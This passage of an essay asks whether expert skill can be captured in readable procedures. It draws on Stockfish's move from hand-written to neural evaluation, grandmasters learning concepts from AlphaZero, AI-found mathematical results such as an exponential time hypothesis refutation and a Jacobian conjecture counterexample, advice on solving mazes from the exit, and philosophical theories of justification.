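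*The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance* (Burns, 2004) examined how much chess skill depends on fast recognition by studying *blitz*, in which each player has five minutes for the whole game, less than 5% of the normal time, and therefore little time to search. Blitz results accounted for up to 81% of the variation in players' ratings, a correlation of 0.9, so someone who plays blitz well is very likely to play well at normal speed.

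This doesn't mean that recognition accounts for 81% of chess skill. People who calculate quickly have an advantage in both kinds of chess, and in the 2011 experiment the best players did search faster. Blitz results could also predict ratings perfectly even if everybody played far worse in blitz. But *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search* reports that a top grandmaster performed only slightly below his normal rating when he played half a dozen other grandmasters at the same time, with little time to look ahead in any game. This is only one player, but it suggests that very strong chess needs less calculation than one might think.

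Chess therefore fits poorly with the idea that people who can explain their thinking have mostly told us how to do the task. Masters can usefully report the moves they calculated. But much of their skill seems to be in recognising what matters, and they can say little about how they do that beyond reporting what they recognised.

### Stockfish's hand-written evaluation

Programmers didn't have to reproduce a master's recognition to build a program that could beat one. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, with an evaluation that people had designed. Programs like Deep Blue made up for cruder judgement by examining vastly more positions than any human could. So a program made of readable rules can play at least as well as a person, which seems to answer the existence question with a yes, although a person who could read each rule couldn't follow the search or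 predict the move.

Stockfish followed the same approach from 2008. Its hand-written evaluation included terms for the pieces each side has, the safety of the kings, how freely the pieces can move, and how much space each side controls. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) describes writing such terms as tedious, with a lot of trial and error, and mentions that Deep Blue's designers included one for "potentially open files". That term makes sense to a chess player, because rooks are strong on files that have no pawns in the way, even though it sounds like one of the commenter's random-looking features.

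In 2020 Stockfish's developers tried replacing this evaluation with a small neural network, known as NNUE, and kept the same kind of search. This made for an unusually direct comparison between readable and opaque judgement. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* gives the results of two large matches:

| | Short games | Longer games, more computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 60,000 | 40,000 |
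| Won by the network version | 24,193 | 12,756 |
| Drawn | 27,264 | 24,567 |
| Won by the hand-written version | 8,543 | 2,677 |
| Rating gain | 93 points | 89 points |

These are points on the *Elo* scale, the usual rating system for chess. A player rated d points above an opponent should score, on average,

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

with a draw counting as half a win. A lead of 93 points gives 63%, which is what the network version scored in the shorter games.

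It managed this even though each evaluation took longer and, according to *Neural Networks for Chess*, the search could look only about half as deep as a result. The network's evaluations had to be good enough to make up for the lost depth.

*Chess AI* (2021) explains that the developers trained the first networks to predict the score that the hand-written evaluation would give after a moderately deep search. The networks therefore learned to estimate the result of a readable procedure without running it. If someone asked why a network scored a position highly, one could answer that the hand-written rules would probably score it highly too after a search several moves deeper. This is a better reason than "such positions tend to win", and anyone with a computer could check it for a particular position.

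That answer works less well now. According to the Stockfish 18 release notes, the developers can now train the networks on more than 100 billion positions scored by Lc0, an open-source program modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero. Lc0's own evaluation is a large neural network.

The gap between the two kinds of evaluation also grew. *SF wiki exploration NNUE training outer flow* quotes an estimate that the hand-written version had become about 250 points weaker than the network, which would mean scoring 19% against it. The developers deleted the hand-written version in August 2023. They wrote in Stockfish's *Remove classical evaluation* that it was probably the best of its kind but no longer mattered for the program's strength, and that it took up about a quarter of the code.

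This is good evidence for the commenter's view that making judgement readable weakens play at the highest level. It is weaker evidence of how much it *has* to weaken play, because the developers froze the hand-written evaluation when they introduced the network, and for three years only the network improved. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* notes that no newer interpretable evaluation exists. With enough work by LLMs, someone might narrow the gap, though perhaps only by adding so many terms that nobody could understand the sum.

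*PAWN* (2026) puts the first Stockfish's rating at 2747 and Stockfish 18's at 3692. The 250-point loss is only about a quarter of that rise, so much of the rise probably came from better search and, before 2020, better hand-written terms.

### Readable search with an opaque evaluation

The commenter thought partly readable programs would be an improvement even if a fully readable one can't compete. A network that picks moves directly is the hardest to understand. A readable search that uses a network to evaluate positions is easier, and a search that uses a sum of features is easier still. Programmers have built all three. One network with 270 million parameters picks moves without any explicit search and has reached a rating of 2750. It dropped closer to amateur level in a version of chess that shuffles the starting pieces, which resembles how Chase and Simon's master lost his advantage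 in recalling random boards.

Stockfish is now a mixed program of the second kind. If its search finds a forced checkmate for White, the network's evaluation doesn't matter, because a person can check that White mates against each of Black's replies. Otherwise the program can display its best line and a score for the final position. A strong player can go through that line and disagree with the score, or test it by having programs play on from the position many times, as one can test an address reader on envelopes. But they can't check by hand the millions of lines that the program rejected.

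The commenter also guessed that programmers could make a network smaller without losing strength by giving it hand-written features. The evidence from Stockfish is mixed. Its developers had kept the old evaluation partly because it might suggest new inputs for the network, but this "did not materialize". In Stockfish 18, however, they added inputs that show more directly which pieces are under threat. That release is up to 46 points stronger than Stockfish 17, though some of the gain comes from improvements to the search. The developers added the new inputs to make the evaluation more accurate, not to shrink the network.

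Other researchers look for readable features inside networks that already play well. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without using human games, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that many human chess concepts could be predicted accurately from its internal activity. *Chessformer* (2026) extracted 8,192 features from a network called Maia-3 and describes them as highly interpretable, based on an annotated sample of 20 from each layer. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), three chess players rated how consistently each feature responded to the same thing.

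These results weaken the claim that strong play must rest on features that look random, because many of the network's features make sense to chess players. But a network with 8,192 intelligible features is harder to follow than a sum of a thousand terms, because the network doesn't just add its features together.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero had learned

A neural network may have learned things about chess that people don't know, and experts may be able to learn them from it. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) tested this with four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

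They began with positions in which AlphaZero's search had found a best line and some worse ones. At each step of a line, the network's internal activity is a long list of numbers, z. The researchers looked for a list of weights, v, that gives the best line at least as high a score as the worse line at every step:

v · z(best) ≥ v · z(worse).

They reversed the inequality when the best line was meant to avoid something. Among the weights that met these conditions, they chose the ones with the smallest total size, which pushes most of them to zero. They called the resulting weights a *concept*.

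To find which concepts could be taught, Schut and colleagues took, for each concept, an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the right moves in positions involving it. They trained that version on some of those positions and tested it on others. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. They then dropped 27.1% of the remainder because human games seemed to contain them already.

Each grandmaster first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's lines for the same puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

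| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But if each concept counts as one observation, their totals imply a standard error of at least 0.3, so the gain is less certain than reported.

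The experiment also had no comparison group. The grandmasters may have learned to look for strange moves in general, as the researchers acknowledge, and some of the later puzzles may have been easier. Schut and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept, which seems right.

The grandmasters saw examples with the answers but were given no rule. This is like the training of an apprentice chick sexer whose teacher says only yes or no, although AlphaZero's lines also showed the grandmasters what would happen next. The method produces no written description of a concept, and the researchers warn that their own descriptions may not fully capture it. So even if the grandmasters learned the concepts, this doesn't give anyone an interpretable procedure for using them.

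One puzzle shows how fully a move can be explained. The grandmaster wanted to put a bishop on a sensible square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward to attack a knight, so that Black would chase it away by pushing a pawn from h7 to h6, and then put it on the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's position was the only difference. Later in the line, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which is normally a bad trade. White stands better after it if the pawn is on h6, because Black's king is exposed, but is lost if the pawn is still on h7.

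"Black's h-pawn has moved one square" looks random in a list of features, but in this position a player can explain why it matters by reciting the moves. When the researchers compared this puzzle with another for the same concept, however, they admitted that it wasn't immediately clear what the two had in common.

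## Mathematical proof: justifying an answer without saying how it was found

Someone who is bad at chess can trust a recommended move only if they trust the player who recommended it. *Using (Uninterpretable) LLMs to Generate Interpretable AI Code* contrasts this with mathematics, where people can check a proof regardless of who wrote it. Skalse infers that if people can justify an answer, they have an interpretable program for the task. Mathematics should be the best case for this inference, because no other field has such conclusive justifications.

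Anyone can check that 8,051 = 83 × 97 with one multiplication: 83 × 100 is 8,300, and subtracting 83 × 3 = 249 leaves 8,051. This proves the claim however someone found the factors, but it doesn't help anyone factor another number, such as 8,049.

### Two ways to find the factors

The mathematician Carl Pomerance was given a problem about the number 8051 in a high-school contest. Futility Closet's *The Clever Way* (2020) quotes him recalling that he thought the organisers surely wouldn't set a problem that required frantic trial and error. He spent a couple of minutes looking for a clever way, got worried, switched to trial and error, and ran out of time.

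The slow method is *trial division*, which means dividing by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on through the prime numbers until one of them goes in exactly. It succeeds at 83, the 23rd prime. The clever way starts from the fact that 8,051 is just below 8,100:

8051 = 8100 − 49 = 90² − 7² = (90 − 7)(90 + 7) = 83 × 97.

To turn this trick for one number into a procedure, we start with the smallest whole number whose square is at least as big as the target, subtract the target from that square, and check whether the remainder is also a square. If it isn't, we try the next whole number. This eventually works for any odd number that isn't prime, but it can take a long time.

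| | 8051 = 83 × 97 | 8049 = 3 × 2683 |
|---|---|---|
| Trial division by primes | 23 divisions | 2 divisions |
| Difference of squares | 1 square | 1,254 squares |

Both procedures are easy to read, and neither is better for every number. The multiplication that justifies the answer doesn't show which one to use. Pomerance's correct guess that the organisers had a shortcut in mind was a better guide.

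For larger numbers, the choice of method matters a great deal. If a 60-digit number is the product of two 30-digit primes, checking the answer still takes one multiplication. But trying every possible divisor would take up to 10³⁰ divisions, or about 30 trillion years at a billion per second. Pomerance later invented the quadratic sieve, which builds on the difference-of-squares idea and lets an ordinary computer factor such a number easily. Anyone who had known only trial division might have wrongly concluded that no practical procedure existed.

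### When a readable method is too slow

Factoring belongs to the class NP because a computer can check proposed factors quickly. "Quickly" here means the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, n, such as n² or n³. The class P contains the problems that a computer can also *solve* that quickly.

In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A computer can check a proposed group in a fraction of a second, because it only has to look at 300 × 299 / 2 = 44,850 pairs. To find a group, it could try every possible set of 300 people, but even among 1,000 users there are more than 10²⁶³ such sets, and nobody knows a significantly faster method.

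No one knows whether every problem in NP is also in P, though Fortnow believes the answer is no. If the answer were yes, a computer could efficiently find a proof of any theorem whose formal proof isn't too long. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow recalls a joke from 2000, when the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of seven problems. The joke was that whoever proved P = NP would get seven million, because they could use the result to solve the other six.

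Settling whether P equals NP would not show whether a particular task has a practical procedure. An algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps counts as quick by the definition, but it would need 10¹⁰⁰ steps even for n = 10. If P and NP are different, ordinary programs may still work well on the cases people care about.

An algorithm from October 2026 is an extreme example of this gap. It solves 3-SAT, a puzzle with n statements that can each be true or false, and a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The solver has to decide whether some combination of trues and falses meets all the conditions. Checking one combination is easy, but there are 2ⁿ of them. The *exponential time hypothesis* held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c above zero. An AI model at OpenAI refuted it with an algorithm whose running time, according to Computational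 Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), is roughly

2^(O(n · log log n / √(log n))).

As n grows, log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero, so the exponent eventually falls below cn however small c is, but only when n is extremely large. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm still searches exhaustively on every input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, which is far more than any computer could store. The limit in the existence question therefore has to apply to the number of steps a procedure takes on cases people actually face, not only to how fast that number grows.

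### A counterexample that came before its explanation

In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, wrote on social media, "hello there the jacobian conjecture is false". Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that Alpöge had used Anthropic's AI model Claude Fable 5.

The conjecture concerns maps that take a list of numbers and return another list of the same length, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. A map's *Jacobian determinant* measures how much it stretches volume near each point. If the determinant is never zero, points that are close enough together always end up in different places. The Jacobian conjecture held that then *no* two points end up in the same place. The counterexample turns x, y and z into

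- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy),
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy),
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z.

The determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all go to (−1/4, 0, 0). For example, the last formula gives 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0 for the second point. A patient student could check the rest by hand. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, verified the counterexample by computer on the day it was announced.

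The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, that brute force was highly unlikely to find such a map. About 1,300 terms in the determinant have to cancel, while a general formula of this degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust.

Tao also set out an explanation that mathematicians worked out afterwards. It starts by multiplying a linear expression by a quadratic one to get a cubic. The cubic (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) comes from three such pairs, because any of its three factors can be the linear expression, with the other two making up the quadratic. So three different inputs give the same output, just as the counterexample sends three points to the same place. But nearby inputs give different outputs when the linear and quadratic expressions have no root in common, because a small change to the cubic moves its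 roots only slightly and one can still tell which root belongs to the linear expression.

This gives a map with the right behaviour, but its inputs are pairs of expressions, not triples of numbers. Tao shows by calculation that restricting the cubics in a certain way makes the allowed pairs correspond exactly to triples. He calls this a miracle and doesn't have "a completely satisfactory geometric explanation" for it.

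Tao's post explains why three points collide, which a reader couldn't learn by checking the formulas. But people constructed this explanation from the finished answer, so it may not resemble how Fable found the map. It also doesn't give a procedure for settling the two-variable case of the conjecture, which is still open.

### What discoverers remember

Human mathematicians can at least say what they remember about a discovery. In *Science and Method* (1908), the French mathematician Henri Poincaré described working for a fortnight on what he later called Fuchsian functions. He then left on a geological excursion, which made him forget his mathematical work. As he stepped onto a bus in Coutances, it occurred to him that the transformations he had used to define the functions were the same as those of non-Euclidean geometry. He felt certain immediately, carried on with his conversation, and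 checked the result when he got home.

Jacques Hadamard collected similar accounts in *The Psychology of Invention in the Mathematical Field* (1945). He was once woken by a noise and immediately saw the solution to a problem he had long been working on, in a direction he hadn't tried. He also asked other mathematicians how they thought. Many reported vague images instead of words, and Albert Einstein replied that words didn't seem to play any part in his thinking.

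These accounts are decent evidence of what the person noticed, such as an idea arriving in one step after weeks of work and a break, but much weaker evidence of what produced the idea. Poincaré thought his unconscious mind had tried many combinations and passed on the most beautiful ones, but he couldn't have observed this. The break may simply have helped him drop an approach that wasn't working, or something may have given him a hint he didn't remember, as happened to people in Maier's pendulum experiment.

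Memory and selection may also distort these accounts. Poincaré published his nearly thirty years after the event. People also have more reason to retell the flashes that turned out to be right, although Poincaré admitted that the same feeling of certainty had sometimes deceived him. *As Thurston Says*, a critique of arguments that rest on isolated quotations from famous mathematicians, reviews evidence that mathematicians' opinions about their own practice are diverse and unstable. Two memorable stories therefore can't show how mathematicians in general make discoveries.

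Researchers can record what an AI system does as well as ask it how it found an answer. When a research version of Claude found a new lower bound in work on the Riemann zeta function, Anthropic reported that its first 650 ideas had all failed. In a second attempt, about 60 copies of the model ran 2,400 commands over a day and a half. Anthropic published Claude's explanation of how it reached the result separately from the technical argument. A reader could compare that explanation with the record of commands, whereas no such record exists for Poincaré's account of his bus ride. But readers still couldn't tell from the record why the model thought of trying those ideas.

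### Checking every step without understanding

In 1985 Michael Sipser asked his doctoral student Fortnow to read a handwritten proof by Johan Håstad. Fortnow recalls in Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026) that he spent many hours on it, until he felt he had checked every step. When he started to present the details, Sipser stopped him and asked for the intuition. "I had nothing," Fortnow writes. He only really understood the result years later, when he and Sophie Laplante wrote a different proof.

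Even someone who can justify every step, then, may have little idea why a theorem is true. The geometer William Thurston argued in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1993) that mathematicians mainly want the understanding Fortnow lacked. When Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved with a massive computation that four colours are enough for any map, many mathematicians were dissatisfied. Thurston thought they wanted a proof that people could understand, and that their dissatisfaction had little to do with doubts about the theorem.

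Thurston also explained why such understanding is hard to write down. One can think of a derivative as the slope of a curve, as a speed, or as what the curve looks like under stronger and stronger microscopes. These ways of thinking suggest different next steps, but the differences start to disappear when people translate them into a formal definition. A reader has to rebuild the way of thinking that the writer left out.

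How much readers have to rebuild depends on what they already know. Thurston found that he could explain some parts of one of his proofs to topologists in two minutes, while analysts needed an hour's lecture before they began to follow. For other parts, it was the other way round. A step that is obvious to one reader may be opaque to another who is equally clever. This is awkward for a standard that requires only that "a person" can understand a step. Thurston's essay is one mathematician's testimony, and *As Thurston Says* uses it as a prominent example of a text that people cite too freely, but Fortnow's experience fits Thurston's account well.

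The proof that refuted the exponential time hypothesis shows how far a proof can now be checked without being understood. OpenAI published it with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step against the rules of logic. People still have to check that the theorem in Lean is the one they meant, as Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) points out. Szeider checked this and found that the Lean theorem correctly stated the intended result, with a slightly weaker bound.

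Within days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted new proofs that aimed for simplicity instead of the best bound, and Fortnow recommended O'Donnell's to anyone who wanted to understand the result. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted another proof, only 18 pages long, which they describe as elementary and self-contained. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, quotes their statement that they had used ChatGPT extensively but that the main ideas for the constructions were their own. None of these people needed a new proof to know that the hypothesis was false.

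Anthropic independently refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm that an internal Claude model found without human input. The archive that hosts the paper, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), labels it "Human understanding: some parts".

Both algorithms broadly fit Skalse's proposal, since an opaque model produced an explicit procedure that people could verify. But these procedures solve 3-SAT, and nobody has a comparable procedure for coming up with the algorithms, as the models did. A readable program could list every possible Lean proof and check each in turn, but it would be far too slow for a theorem like this one.

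### Public steps and private taste

Science might seem to show that people understand their own thinking quite well, and one participant in another forum discussion about AI safety argued along these lines. The participant granted that people can't break most of their concepts down into basic operations and have to reconstruct their intuitions about grammar from the outside. But people can call up concepts such as "cat" and "tree", know what they mean and reason with them, and the participant said this understood part of their knowledge includes all of science and technology.

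Another participant replied that science is the wrong comparison because it is a collective effort. Scientists have to pass on their work for others to build on it, so science has to accumulate through mostly understandable steps. But the individual steps inside one mind may be very hard to understand. The participant's example was *research taste*, the sense of which problems and approaches are worth pursuing.

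This reply seems largely right, and it explains why a library of proofs gives a misleading picture of how mathematicians think. A proof gets into the library because other people can follow it. The hunch that led to the proof doesn't have to make sense to anyone else, and authors usually leave it out, along with failed approaches.

Thurston's experience also supports the reply, though with a complication. Early in his career he proved major theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, and wrote them up in a difficult style that assumed a lot of background. Within a couple of years, other mathematicians were leaving the field, which he attributed partly to the difficulty of learning from his papers and partly to the lack of credit left for others to earn. In his next field he put much more effort into teaching people his way of thinking, and the field flourished. He gave many talks and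 mailed about 1,200 people notes in which he tried to communicate his real thoughts. Even so, readers told him that their seminars had needed three weeks to work out the details of a single section. Thurston also observed that mathematicians talking one-on-one use gestures and pictures that don't get into their papers, so they can pass on some of their thinking without writing it down as steps.

"Mostly understandable" also can't mean that each scientist understands everything they use. Fortnow gave up on fully understanding several famous proofs in his own field and trusted the authors and other readers. Lean also lets mathematicians rely on a theorem whose proof nobody has yet understood. The argument that shared knowledge must grow through understandable steps was stronger when people had to do all the checking themselves.

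Mathematical taste is still harder to put into a form that others can check. A mathematician who chooses one problem over another for the next year can give reasons, perhaps that the first resembles something they have solved before. A colleague may find these reasons persuasive but can't check them as they would check a factorization, by multiplying two numbers. The colleague may also never learn whether the choice was right, because nobody will see what work on the other problem would have produced.

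## Advice about mazes: where a chain of why-questions ends

People can test advice about mazes in minutes, whereas a mathematician may never find out whether it was good advice to work on one problem and not another. Skalse's example of a rule that people can understand without a deeper reason is that it is often a good idea to start a maze from the end. Plenty of people use this tip without knowing why it works. In the comments on *Problem Solving with Mazes and Crayon* (2018), by johnswentworth, a reader called Apollo13 recalls discovering as a child that it worked really well, but always being confused about why it was easier.

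Skalse would still count the tip as interpretable, since every series of why-questions eventually ends. But in this case the first few questions have answers.

### Why the exit can be the easier end

The tip seems as though it should make no difference, because the route between the start and the exit is the same in both directions. Suppose a maze has no loops, so that a single path joins the two ends and every other corridor is a dead end. A solver tries corridors in random order and explores each wrong one completely before coming back. Where a side branch leaves the path, the solver takes the branch first half the time, whichever end they started from. Side branches therefore add the same amount of exploring, on average, in both directions.

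The ends themselves can differ, though. Suppose four corridors leave the start. One is the right path, and the other three lead into dead-end systems of 20 squares each. Further along, the path has five side branches of 6 squares. Only one corridor leaves the exit. Each wrong corridor has a one-in-two chance of being tried before the right one, so someone who begins at the start can expect to waste

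½ × (3 × 20) + ½ × (5 × 6) = 30 + 15 = 45 squares.

Someone who begins at the exit wastes only the 15 squares in the side branches. They never enter the three large systems, because they finish when they reach the start.

| Where the three large dead-end systems are | Expected waste from the start | Expected waste from the exit |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 45 squares | 15 squares |
| At the exit | 15 squares | 45 squares |
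| Three at each end | 45 squares | 45 squares |

The advice therefore depends on how people draw mazes. *Solve mazes by starting at the exit*, a blog post by someone who drew huge mazes in junior high school, explains why the case in the first row might be common. A designer who expects people to begin at the entrance can put six corridors there, five of them dead ends. Good designers know this advice and make it useless by branching the maze from both ends.

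People don't choose at random, and designers can exploit that too. Many people take whichever corridor points towards the goal. If all five side branches pointed towards the exit, someone doing this could walk 30 unnecessary squares when starting from the entrance, and perhaps none when working back from the exit. Another of johnswentworth's readers describes a hedge maze at Egeskov Castle in Denmark where people who keep heading for the goal loop endlessly. They do better by choosing the paths that seem to lead away from it.

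If nobody has designed a puzzle to be hard to solve forwards, starting from the goal should have no advantage on average. Ren, Ichter and Majumdar (2024), in *Thinking Forward and Backward*, came close to testing this when they had GPT-4o find the shortest route through random networks of points. The model did better in whichever direction a standard search program needed fewer steps. But for networks of 12 points with two-way links, its success rates were nearly the same, at 82.5% working forwards and 84.5% when it first swapped the start and the goal.

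When the researchers instead asked it to write the route from the goal back to the start, without swapping the two, it solved only 74.5%. With one-way links, this change lowered its success from 62.5% to 29%. Ren and colleagues suspect the model is worse at planning backwards because it generates text from beginning to end and because of biases in its training data. So whether the tip helps can also depend on who follows it.

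### Where the answers run out

Someone who asks why they should start a maze from the exit can be told that fewer wrong corridors lead away from it. If they ask why, the answer is that designers expect people to begin at the entrance and put the dead ends there. If they ask why anyone should think the designer of *this* maze did so, the answer is that starting from the exit was quicker in most of the mazes people have tried. If they ask why the next maze should be like those, most people can only mention the past mazes again.

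This chain ends in a statistical regularity, as we would expect from Skalse's argument. But the earlier answers are useful. Someone who knows that the tip works because of the dead ends can improve it by counting the corridors at each end and starting where there are fewer. Suppose half the mazes in a book have the large dead-end systems at the start and half have them at the exit. Always starting from the same end, whichever it is, wastes 30 squares on average, while counting first wastes 15.

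Even if every chain of reasons ends, it still matters where it ends. Otherwise, "because I said so" would be a good answer to the first why-question.

The regularity at the end of the chain is also less clear than it looks. Gurkenglas, another of johnswentworth's readers, suggested to Apollo13 that designers may make mazes hard from the front, but also offered two less likely explanations. One is that people switch to the exit only when a maze is hard from the start, so switching usually makes it easier. The other is that they have already explored a little from the start, so they know where they are heading when they work from the exit.

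Those two explanations support switching ends when stuck, but only the explanation about designers supports starting from the exit. Apollo13's memories of success might fit all three explanations. So "On average, this works well" could be true of what Apollo13 did but false of the advice Apollo13 would give a friend. Someone could test the advice by randomly assigning people to start at one end or the other and timing them.

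### Endless, circular or stopping

If we ask for a reason for each reason, we get a sequence that philosophers call the *regress of reasons*. Klein explains in *Infinitism* that it seems to have three possible outcomes. It may go on forever, in which case giving a reason seems to achieve nothing, because another is always needed. It may return to an earlier reason, which is arguing in a circle. Or it may stop at a reason that has no further reason to support it, which looks arbitrary. In the second century AD, the sceptic Sextus Empiricus used this problem to argue that people should suspend judgement. Philosophers who reject that conclusion have defended each of the three outcomes.

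*Foundationalism* is the view that some beliefs can support others without needing further reasons themselves. It has been the dominant view since Aristotle, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinitism in Epistemology*. The main argument for it is that inference only passes justification from one belief to another. Suppose the tip is justified if the belief that designers favour the entrance is justified, and that belief is justified if some further belief is. Nobody has yet shown that any of these beliefs is justified. David Hume thought the chain had to end in some fact "present to your memory or senses". For the maze tip, that could be a clear memory of solving a maze from the exit in under a minute.

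The usual objection is that someone can always ask whether clear memories are likely to be true. If the solver says no or isn't sure, they shouldn't have relied on one. If they say yes, they have given a further reason, so the memory wasn't the end of the chain. A foundationalist can reply that the memory supported the tip before anybody asked, and that being able to answer the question is an extra achievement. This reply seems reasonable, but foundationalists must still explain which beliefs can provide support in this way and why.

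Defenders of *infinitism* accept the objection and conclude that no reason is beyond challenge. They hold that a justified belief needs an endless supply of different reasons. Critics since Aristotle have replied that people have finite minds. Infinitists answer that the reasons only have to be available, and that a person has to give only as many as the conversation calls for. But hardly anyone has given an example of such a supply for an ordinary belief.

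Endless chains may also be too easy to construct. Let P be "starting from the exit will be quicker". One can support P with "Q, and if Q then P", support that with "R, and if R then all of that", and so on forever. The same method gives an equally long chain for "starting from the exit will *not* be quicker". Something other than length must make one chain better than the other, and it might also justify a belief at the end of a short chain. Klein thinks that stricter conditions on which reasons count as available would keep both chains from being available at once. Fumerton (2014), in *Infinitism*, concedes that infinitists have a plausible account of when someone can *defend* a belief, but denies that it is an account of when the belief is justified.

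According to *coherentism*, a system of beliefs is justified by how well its parts support one another, and a single belief is justified by fitting into such a system, so reasons don't have to form a line. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* compares this to witnesses in court, whose agreement can settle a case that no single testimony could. Someone's memories of mazes, a designer's description of the craft and the count of dead ends might together support the tip in this way.

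The comparison also shows that agreement between sources supports a belief only if each source is more reliable than chance. Suppose three witnesses independently say whether a car was red, and each is right 70% of the time. If both answers were equally likely beforehand and all three say yes, the odds in favour are (0.7/0.3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, so the car is 93% likely to have been red. If each witness answers by tossing a coin, the odds are (0.5/0.5)³, or 1 to 1, so their agreement is no evidence that the car was red.

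This is a version of the standard objection to coherentism. Two well-made fairy tales can each be coherent and still contradict each other, so coherence alone doesn't seem to indicate truth. Most influential coherentists respond by giving a special role to beliefs based closely on experience. That brings them close to a weak foundationalism, in which observations start with a little credibility and gain more when they agree.

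Skalse remarks that people eventually have no more answers, and infinitists agree that every chain anyone actually recites comes to an end. They dispute whether the last reason is good enough. Skalse needs to say that it sometimes is, which is plausible, but some last reasons are still better than others. "It worked on the last twenty mazes" is a better reason than "it felt right", even if the speaker can't justify either one further.

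### Norman, who is always right and has no idea why

As a child, Apollo13 couldn't answer even the first why-question, and some philosophers think that needn't matter. In "What Is Justified Belief?" (1979), Alvin Goldman proposed *reliabilism*, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, one that mostly produces true beliefs. The believer doesn't have to know that the process is reliable. On this view, knowing about the fingerprints doesn't justify the juror's verdict if the juror reached it because of the man's shifty manner.

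For Goldman, an inferred belief is justified only if the inference mostly gives true results from true inputs and the beliefs that go into it are themselves justified. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), this chain has to go back to processes that don't take beliefs as inputs, such as perception. On this view, the regress ends with a process that mostly produces true beliefs, even if the person has no reason for trusting it.

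It isn't obvious which process to assess, though. Someone who starts a placemat maze from the exit may be "using a trick that has worked before", "following a tip about mazes" or "following a tip about mazes for children". All three may be true, but their success rates could be very different, because the tip works on mazes by naive designers and not on mazes in general. Philosophers call this the *generality problem*. A common reply is to use whatever description people would naturally give, but that doesn't decide between "mazes" and "mazes for children", which are both natural.

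Laurence BonJour raised a different objection in 1980 with the example of Norman, which Beddor (2026) discusses in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*. Norman is a clairvoyant whose hunches are always right. He has never checked them and has no evidence for or against his having this power. One day he gets a hunch that the US president is in New York, and he believes it. His clairvoyance is reliable, so reliabilism implies that his belief is justified. BonJour thinks it plainly isn't. If Norman believes he is clairvoyant, he has no reason for that belief. If he doesn't, then as far as he knows he had no way to find out where the president is, and he ought to dismiss the idea as a hunch.

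Reliabilists have several replies. Goldman doubted that Norman could have no evidence against his power. A grown man with such a power would surely have noticed that his hunches kept coming true, so his not having noticed is a reason to think he lacks it. Beddor tests this reply with Baby Norman, who believes by clairvoyance that his father is in the kitchen. The baby hasn't had time to notice any such pattern, and Beddor is inclined to think his belief is justified. Readers may disagree, but the baby's case does seem different from the man's.

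Jack Lyons suggests that the origin of Norman's power is the problem. In his view, a reliable faculty justifies beliefs directly only if it developed through a mixture of learning and innate constraints, as eyesight does. Lyons imagines an alien from a species that evolved clairvoyance, whose belief about its president seems justified. Beddor responds with the alien's cousin, who was born without the power and gained it an hour later from radioactive waste. To Beddor, her belief seems just as justified, although her power did not develop in the way Lyons requires.

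Goldman later suggested that people who judge Norman may carry mental lists of good and bad ways to form beliefs, and that clairvoyance resembles things on the bad list. This might explain why people think Norman is unjustified, but it doesn't show whether they are right.

Goldman's first reply seems the most convincing, but it depends on the evidence Norman has, and Goldman wanted to explain justification without using notions like evidence. If that evidence matters, a reliable process isn't enough by itself to justify a belief.

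We may not need to settle this for the maze tip. Someone who hears "do this, because on average it works well" has been given a reason, whereas Norman has no record of successes to support his hunch. If he wrote down fifty hunches, checked them in the newspaper and found them all correct, BonJour's complaint would lose most of its force, even though Norman still couldn't explain how clairvoyance works. Similarly, chick sexers can't fully explain their method, but they have a record of accuracy when a hatchery counts their mistakes. Skalse's kind of rule is therefore easier to defend than Norman's hunch, as long as somebody has kept count and the cases they counted resemble the next one.

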